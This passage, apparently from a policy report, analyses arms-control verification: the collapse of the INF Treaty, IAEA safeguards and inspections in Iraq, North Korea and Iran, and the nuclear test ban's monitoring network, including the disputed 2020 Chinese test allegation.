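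At talks in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile if the United States demonstrated that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. American officials refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but officials from the United States and other NATO countries did not attend. Russian officers said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

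Andrea Thompson of the State Department argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could travel. She was right about a canister on display, since looking at it does not show what engine or fuel is inside. Both sides might have learned more by reviewing flight data together. The Congressional Research Service describes one way to do this, in which the United States would list the suspicious tests and Russia would share its data from them. But Coats said that Russia refused even to answer questions about the long flights.

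### Russia's counter-charges

Russia made three accusations of its own. Its complaint about the target rockets in American missile defence tests was weak, because the treaty allowed booster rockets for research and these had never carried weapons. A second complaint concerned armed drones, which arguably fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift. American officials replied that a drone is not a missile because it returns to base and can be used again.

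Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 launcher was stronger. US Navy ships use the Mk-41 to fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a version on land in Romania, where it became operational in 2016, and planned another in Poland. Russia said these launchers could fire Tomahawks at targets on its territory. The United States answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and fire-control equipment and had never launched a cruise missile, but satellites cannot detect whether software is missing. The Congressional Research Service found that the launchers did not fit the treaty's definition of a banned launcher. It also noted that earlier agreements had required visible differences between similar systems, while the INF Treaty did not.

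The US Army has since built Typhon, a mobile land launcher that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that engineers could adapt the design for use on land, but not that anyone had adapted the launchers in Romania. Allowing a visit to the Romanian site would have been a fairly small concession for the United States and would have deprived Moscow of its most persuasive argument.

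### What other governments could see

The 9M729 was a far greater threat to Europe than to the United States, and any American land-based missiles sent in response would need European hosts. Washington therefore needed its allies to believe the accusation, but they had little evidence of their own. A country with good satellites might photograph the launcher, but a photograph does not show a missile's range. The first reaction in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) was that the violation was very serious "if true". *NASIC Removes Russian INF-Violating Missile From Report*, by the nuclear analyst Kristensen, describes how a US Air Force intelligence centre published a report in 2017 that listed a ground-launched version of a Russian naval missile, then issued a corrected version without it.

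Allied governments received classified briefings but were slower than Washington to accuse Russia publicly. In 2014 NATO asked Russia to ensure full compliance but did not declare a violation. In October 2018 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". Germany and others then pressed for one last attempt at diplomacy, according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). On 4 December, days after Coats described the tests in public, NATO's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

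It is unclear how much the new disclosures mattered, since Trump had already announced in October that the United States would leave. The allies may have been more convinced, or they may have wanted to avoid a public split. Either way, their declaration blamed Russia before the treaty ended. Germany's foreign minister, who still wanted to save the treaty, said in January 2019 that Russia had a missile that violated it and should destroy the missile.

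### Withdrawal and the Russian moratorium

Each party could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. On 4 December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 2 February 2019 both countries suspended their participation, and the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal. The White House said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed. The treaty ended on 2 August.

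Putin then promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones were there, and invited the United States to do the same. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 he also proposed letting NATO check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and letting Russia inspect the American launchers in Romania and Poland. These inspections could have shown whether the missiles were in Kaliningrad, but not how many Russia had elsewhere. In January 2022 the United States said it was willing to discuss limits on such missiles, but broke off the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month.

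Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Foreign Ministry pointed to Typhon launchers that the US Army had taken to the Philippines in 2024 and Australia in 2025 (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Russia had deployed the 9M729 long before then, and in November 2024 it had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Because the moratorium had never been verified, other governments could measure little change when it ended.

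Russia has since put the Oreshnik into serial production and arranged to base it in Belarus. In May 2026 it also moved some nuclear warheads there, according to *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026). The United States had intended to station Tomahawks and other long-range missiles in Germany from 2026, but a proposed troop cut put this in doubt. The German defence ministry said that nobody had made a final decision (tportal, *Ako SAD vojno napusti Europu, Rusi je mogu rutinski zgaziti*, 2026). In July Germany agreed to buy Tomahawks itself (Bulleri, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, 2026). European countries are also developing their own missiles, most of them due from 2027, according to *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (YAC News, 2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal.

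### Why the treaty collapsed

The Russian violation was the immediate cause of the treaty's collapse. The American evidence for it remains largely secret, but it convinced two administrations of different parties and eventually NATO. Russia also changed its account, which makes its denial less credible. Yet the violation alone does not explain the collapse. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a significant military advantage, so by Nitze's standard the United States could have stayed in the treaty while it prepared a response. It did so for more than four years after the 2014 finding, but its meetings and sanctions penalised Russia too little to change its policy.

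Russia's reasons for cheating also predated the dispute. According to a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, Russia's defence minister raised the possibility of withdrawal with his American counterpart in 2005. Two years later he told Washington that Russia wanted the missiles the treaty banned to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia could have withdrawn openly, but Coats believed that it stayed in to keep the United States bound while Russia built its force.

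Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and by the American account the secret programme had probably begun by the mid-2000s. Continued inspections would probably not have caught it, because they covered listed sites and the monitors at Votkinsk were looking for ballistic missiles. Even inspectors standing beside a 9M729 could not have determined its range from the outside. The United States found the violation without inspections. Continuing them might still have helped by keeping the two sides' experts in regular contact and the commission in use, but it is difficult to say whether that would have made Moscow more willing to answer questions.

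China was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned for Russia and the United States, and Trump gave this as a reason for leaving. Both governments had supported opening the treaty to other countries in 2007, but none joined. China's absence cannot explain the timing, since China had never been in the treaty and the Trump administration still called the treaty a pillar of international security in December 2017. Concern about China fits the later deployments better. The US Army took its new launchers to the Philippines and Australia, while the deployment to Germany stalled. China therefore probably influenced the decision to leave rather than stay and answer Russia with sea-based missiles, but without Russia's violation, Washington would have had trouble getting NATO to agree to withdrawal.

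## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections by the IAEA

China belonged to neither New START nor the INF Treaty, but it is a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The NPT now has 191 parties, almost all the world's states, and most of them have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that they keep this promise. Some writers propose the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. IAEA inspectors have caught several governments breaking the rules, but making those governments comply has been much harder because that depends on the UN Security Council.

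### The bargain

The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

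India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A party can leave on three months' notice under a supreme-interests clause like the INF Treaty's. This creates a danger of breakout, since a state can legally build enrichment plants under inspection, then withdraw and use them to make material for weapons.

### How safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, usually to less than 5% for power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Civilian programmes also use enrichment and reprocessing plants, so safeguards track the material rather than forbid the technology.

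A state first declares all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that holds it. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings to learn where material enters and leaves, and where someone could remove it unnoticed. The operator records every movement and periodically measures everything on hand. The material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

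If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 507 kg, then 3 kg is missing. Someone may have taken it, or the scales may be slightly off. In a large plant, measurement error can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors cannot use its accounts to rule out a loss of 80 kg.

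Seals and cameras help close this gap. After weighing a cylinder of uranium, inspectors can seal it, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, they do not need to weigh it again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record is broken, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they cannot easily tell whether someone removed material in the meantime.

IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh cylinders and send samples to laboratories. They also wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths, a method called environmental sampling that the agency adopted in the 1990s. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle, so inspectors may learn from dust that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared.

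If a state does not resolve the inspectors' questions, the IAEA's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The IAEA can cut off its technical assistance, but only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

### Significant quantities and timeliness

The IAEA plans its inspections around two numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect that such an amount has gone missing. This goal is shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon quickly, and it corresponds to the "critical time" in *Timely inspection and deterrence*.

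| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The figure for highly enriched uranium refers only to the uranium-235 in it. At 60% enrichment, a significant quantity is therefore

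25 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42 kg of uranium,

and at 90% it is about 28 kg. The quantities allow for losses in manufacture, but critics consider them too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. They checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found it in place. In other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment and had separated a few grams of plutonium. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel to build a single bomb.

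Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them access to any site. They then found large enrichment plants elsewhere in the country. The accounts of declared material had been correct, but Iraq had not declared everything.

In response, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared buildings at nuclear sites, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples elsewhere to look for secret nuclear work. The host state may cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, which eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off somewhat.

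The IAEA also changed Code 3.1, its rule on when states must report new nuclear facilities. The old version normally let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the facility. The modified version requires a state to report a facility as soon as it decides to build it. More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but the NPT does not require it, so a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline.

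### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the equipment. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio between them shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, and the plutonium did not match the waste.

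North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, though nobody could tell how much. By some American estimates, it was enough for one or two bombs. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993, and North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to comply but imposed no penalty.

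North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the following month it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

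The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, and satellites now provide much of its information about the country. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Board that North Korea was expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Workers had finished the exterior of the extension by the end of October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

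### Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed several sanctions resolutions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

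In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five recognised nuclear powers and Germany. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than about 203 kg of it. That amount contained

203 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.5 kg of uranium-235,

less than a third of what one bomb would need. Iran would also run only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

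Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor uranium mills and centrifuge workshops. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. If it refused a visit to an undeclared site, a dispute procedure had to settle the matter within 24 days. Critics thought 24 days was long enough to hide small-scale work and objected that the main limits would expire.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with its limits. President Trump objected to the deal's expiry dates and its lack of limits on missiles. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Two months later it started enriching uranium to 60%.

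Uranium enriched to 60% is much closer to weapons grade, about 90%, than it sounds. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant must remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%.

By 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The uranium-235 in that stock came to

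440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg,

or 10.6 significant quantities. The figure is mostly a measurement, since inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock themselves. No other state without nuclear weapons under the treaty has produced uranium enriched to that level.

### Iran since the strikes of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, but the attacks prevented the first inspection, which was due on 13 June. Inspectors have still not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

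Iran suspended cooperation in July, but two months later it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on a procedure for inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had missed. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on the uranium stockpile, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

In early February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to check the tunnels, but Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. The IAEA's reports leave its knowledge in November 2026 as follows:

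| Subject | What inspectors know |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Inspected in June and September 2026 |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg in June 2025; current amount and location unknown |
| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants | Damage visible by satellite; no access |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
| Centrifuges | No access to workshops since February 2021 |

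The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Even 200 kg would be nearly five significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, so they have missed about 17 checks since the first attacks. Their November report, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, therefore stated that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which does not show that it has.

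Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, accused the other side of blaming the victim. The military danger is real, since American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

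Physical danger cannot fully explain Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, yet it admitted inspectors there in June. Of the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not hit, Iran has opened only the three at Bushehr since the second war. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that no technical reason prevented access.

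Iran's better argument is that its enemies could use an accurate inventory to choose targets. The IAEA promises confidentiality, but it reports to a Board on which the United States sits, and journalists regularly obtain its restricted reports. Coe and Vaynman found a less severe form of this trade-off in Iraq. That risk makes Iran's refusal understandable but not lawful, since the IAEA maintains that a state can never suspend its safeguards agreement. Grossi has suggested gradual technical steps, which might start at the undamaged sites.

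### Detection without enforcement

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, partly because they had no right to look for it. They found within months that North Korea's declaration was false, and in Iran they measured the growing uranium stockpile and found traces of undeclared work. Inspectors have therefore been fairly good at detecting violations since 1991, though their success in Iran also owed much to the exiles who revealed the Natanz facility.

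Enforcement has depended on whether the Security Council's five permanent members agree. They are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, and each can veto a resolution. They agreed to disarm Iraq in 1991, but only after it had invaded Kuwait. They also agreed on sanctions against Iran between 2006 and 2010. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy and probably helped bring it to the 2015 deal. Their agreement on North Korea has faded, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions there.

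The 2015 Iran deal included a partial way around the Security Council veto. Any participant could restore the old sanctions by declaring a serious breach, unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so none could block the sanctions' return by itself. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China rejected the step as unlawful. By then Iran had already enriched uranium to 60% and its nuclear sites had been bombed.

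On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action (AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). At a Council meeting in October, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by the Board's November meeting.

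Israel and the United States responded with force, without the Security Council's authority. Supporters can argue that the attacks did what sanctions had failed to do, since Iran lost its main enrichment plants. But the attacks also ended the IAEA's continuity of knowledge. Uranium enriched to 60% needs so little further enrichment to reach weapons grade that a small surviving plant could be enough, and inspectors cannot say whether the plant at Isfahan works. Other governments may also notice that North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack, while Iran was bombed as a member. It is too early to tell whether any of them will act on this.

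### Article VI and the 2026 Review Conference

Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognised powers have not kept their promise under Article VI to pursue disarmament. The article sets no deadline, but in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, partly in return for promises of further steps towards disarmament. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accuses nuclear-armed states of expanding their arsenals and provoking proliferation, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

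The nuclear powers reply that Article VI requires negotiations in good faith but sets no date for disarmament, which they say depends on security conditions. Kommersant reported that Russia's foreign ministry argued that the collapse of regional and global security had shaped the outcome of the 2026 conference. Washington and Moscow can also point to large cuts, as the number of warheads worldwide fell by more than 80%, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025.

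This reply was stronger while Russia and the United States were still reducing their forces by treaty. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI obliges states to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but the two largest nuclear powers are not holding any now. Trump, Putin and Xi did include a pledge on non-proliferation in their Shenzhen declaration.

The parties hold a review conference about every five years to judge how the treaty is working and agree on further steps. Decisions require consensus, so any participating state can block one. The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward for adoption. Negotiators had already cut all mention of North Korea's programme from the draft, along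 with a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

Do Hung Viet said that no one had blocked consensus, but called a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*. The United States had insisted on naming Iran. Iran objected to being singled out and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. Rebecca Johnson, a disarmament specialist, accused Washington and Moscow of trying to undermine or ignore their disarmament commitments, according to the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

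*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, because a single regional issue has caused each of the last three to fail. In 2015 the issue was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian control. Following this advice might well produce a final document, but it would be hard to justify a review of the NPT that left out Iran when inspectors cannot find its uranium. The treaty and its safeguards agreements remain legally binding without a final document, so the failure did not change Iran's obligations to the IAEA or the nuclear powers' obligations under Article VI.

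## The nuclear test ban and its monitoring network

When the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, they promised to complete a nuclear test ban by the following year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. It has never entered into force, yet only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since India and Pakistan did so in 1998. In February 2026, the nuclear weapons expert Ankit Panda told NPR (2026) that the world was in its longest period without a test since 1945. The same month, the United States accused China of having tested in secret.

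### Nine missing ratifications

Earlier treaties had restricted testing without ending it. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Diplomats negotiated the full ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The talks ended without consensus in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

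The treaty takes effect only when 44 states named in its Annex 2 have all ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Each of them can therefore keep the treaty out of force, and nine still do:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

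In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the test ban treaty, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not on the list of states that must ratify it first.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could catch others cheating or keep its own warheads reliable without tests. Russia said it withdrew its ratification to be on an equal footing with the United States. Russia remains a signatory, and signatories must not act against a treaty's purpose even before it takes effect. In October 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty. It cast the only vote against, with 168 in favour (Rusten, 2026, *Preserving the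 Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

### From a signal to a bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already runs the monitoring network that the treaty calls for. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
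| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |

In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of the planned 337.

The network first detects an underground explosion as a slight tremor at a seismic station. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Combining readings from 16 sensors can make a signal up to four times clearer against background noise. Software divides the average shaking over a short period by the average over a longer one and records a possible signal when the ratio passes a set threshold.

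The data centre in Vienna then automatically searches for a place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts check the resulting list of events and publish a reviewed bulletin. About 60% of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

Analysts also look at the type of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves as rock slides along a fault. Waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, so the network must also detect radioactive gas or dust, which may stay underground or take weeks to reach a station.

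The network detected all six North Korean tests, whose magnitudes ranged from about 4.1 in 2006 to about 6.1 in 2017. A station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and a Japanese station detected gas 55 days after the 2013 test. No station found any gas from the 2009 test.

### How small a test can hide

Seismologists often estimate the magnitude m of an explosion from its yield Y, in kilotons of TNT, with the formula

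m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

The formula applies to explosions in direct contact with hard rock in geologically stable regions, such as the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The same explosion in Nevada produces a lower magnitude. The American committee that judged Soviet tests in the 1980s was split over that difference. The formula is also less reliable well below a kiloton.

A one-kiloton test produces a seismic magnitude of 4.45. The CTBTO says its network can identify tests of about 500 tons or more, or a magnitude of about 4.2. North Korea's 2017 test had an estimated yield of about 160 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

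A tester can weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In the best recorded case, in salt, this cut the apparent yield 70-fold, according to a National Academies of Sciences report summarised in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). The National Academies expected only a 20- to 40-fold reduction in harder rock.

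| Where a one-kiloton device explodes | Apparent yield | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| In contact with hard rock | 1,000 tons | 4.45 |
| In a cavity in hard rock | 25–50 tons | 3.2–3.5 |
| In a cavity in salt | 14 tons | 3.1 |

Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius. To dig a spherical cavity of that size, the tester would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock without being detected by satellite. Gas can also leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

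By comparing new recordings with those of earlier events at the same place, analysts can detect signals about ten times weaker than the standard method can. Two specialists at a Livermore research centre wrote in 2020 that this could reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. Proving what caused a tremor is still harder than detecting it.

### The accusation against China

At the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had voiced suspicions since 2019 but had not previously accused China directly of violating its obligations as a signatory.

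Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw described the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026).

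Applied to a magnitude of 2.75, the formula gives

log₁₀(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27,

or about 5 tons. The State Department estimated 10 tons, and the Norwegian seismologist Ben Dando suggested tens of tons. Such differences are unsurprising, because an error of only 0.3 in the magnitude changes the yield 2.5-fold.

Rombach (2026), in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, multiplies the American figure by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling, the muffling of a blast in a cavity, and gets a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. He considers that too powerful for a permitted experiment, and so a sign of a nuclear explosion. But this larger figure assumes that China muffled the blast. Without a cavity, the signal fits a chemical explosion of a few tons, as the analyst Christopher Wright pointed out in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Rombach accepts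 that the evidence is inconclusive.

The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. It then reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak to determine their cause. Their published coordinates are almost 60 kilometres apart. This counts against the reading available to supporters of the accusation, that an explosion was followed by the collapse of its cavity, because both would occur in the same place. The distance may only reflect how hard it is to locate such weak signals, but in that case the coordinates are also too imprecise to place the events firmly at the test site.

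Dando's organisation, NORSAR, found strong compressional waves, which are typical of an explosion. It warned that when only one station has a good recording, an earthquake can show the same pattern, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. Kitov searched the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June and found 30 small events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at times of day and in places that suggested mining or other industry. No analyst had checked these automatic detections, and he did not identify any of them as a test.

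China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, said China was keeping its commitment to suspend tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Beijing did not explain the tremors. The geophysicist Paul Richards believes China's earthquake network must have better recordings, and has urged its seismologists to share them. Washington may also have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to say. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned such a test, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but does not prove a nuclear one.

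If the treaty were in force, any party could request an on-site inspection, but 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve it. Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. The search area could be no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction, so a single inspection could not cover both locations that the CTBTO published.

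### The dispute over zero yield

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define "nuclear explosion". The United States says its negotiators agreed that the term covers any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however little energy it releases. This is known as the zero-yield standard.

In a chain reaction, neutrons from splitting atoms split other atoms. If 1,000 splits cause 900 more, and those cause 810, the reaction dies out after about 10,000 splits. Such a reaction is subcritical, and the treaty permits subcritical experiments. If every 1,000 splits cause 1,100 more, the number of splits per round grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 rounds. That reaction is supercritical, even if it releases less energy than the chemical explosive that started it.

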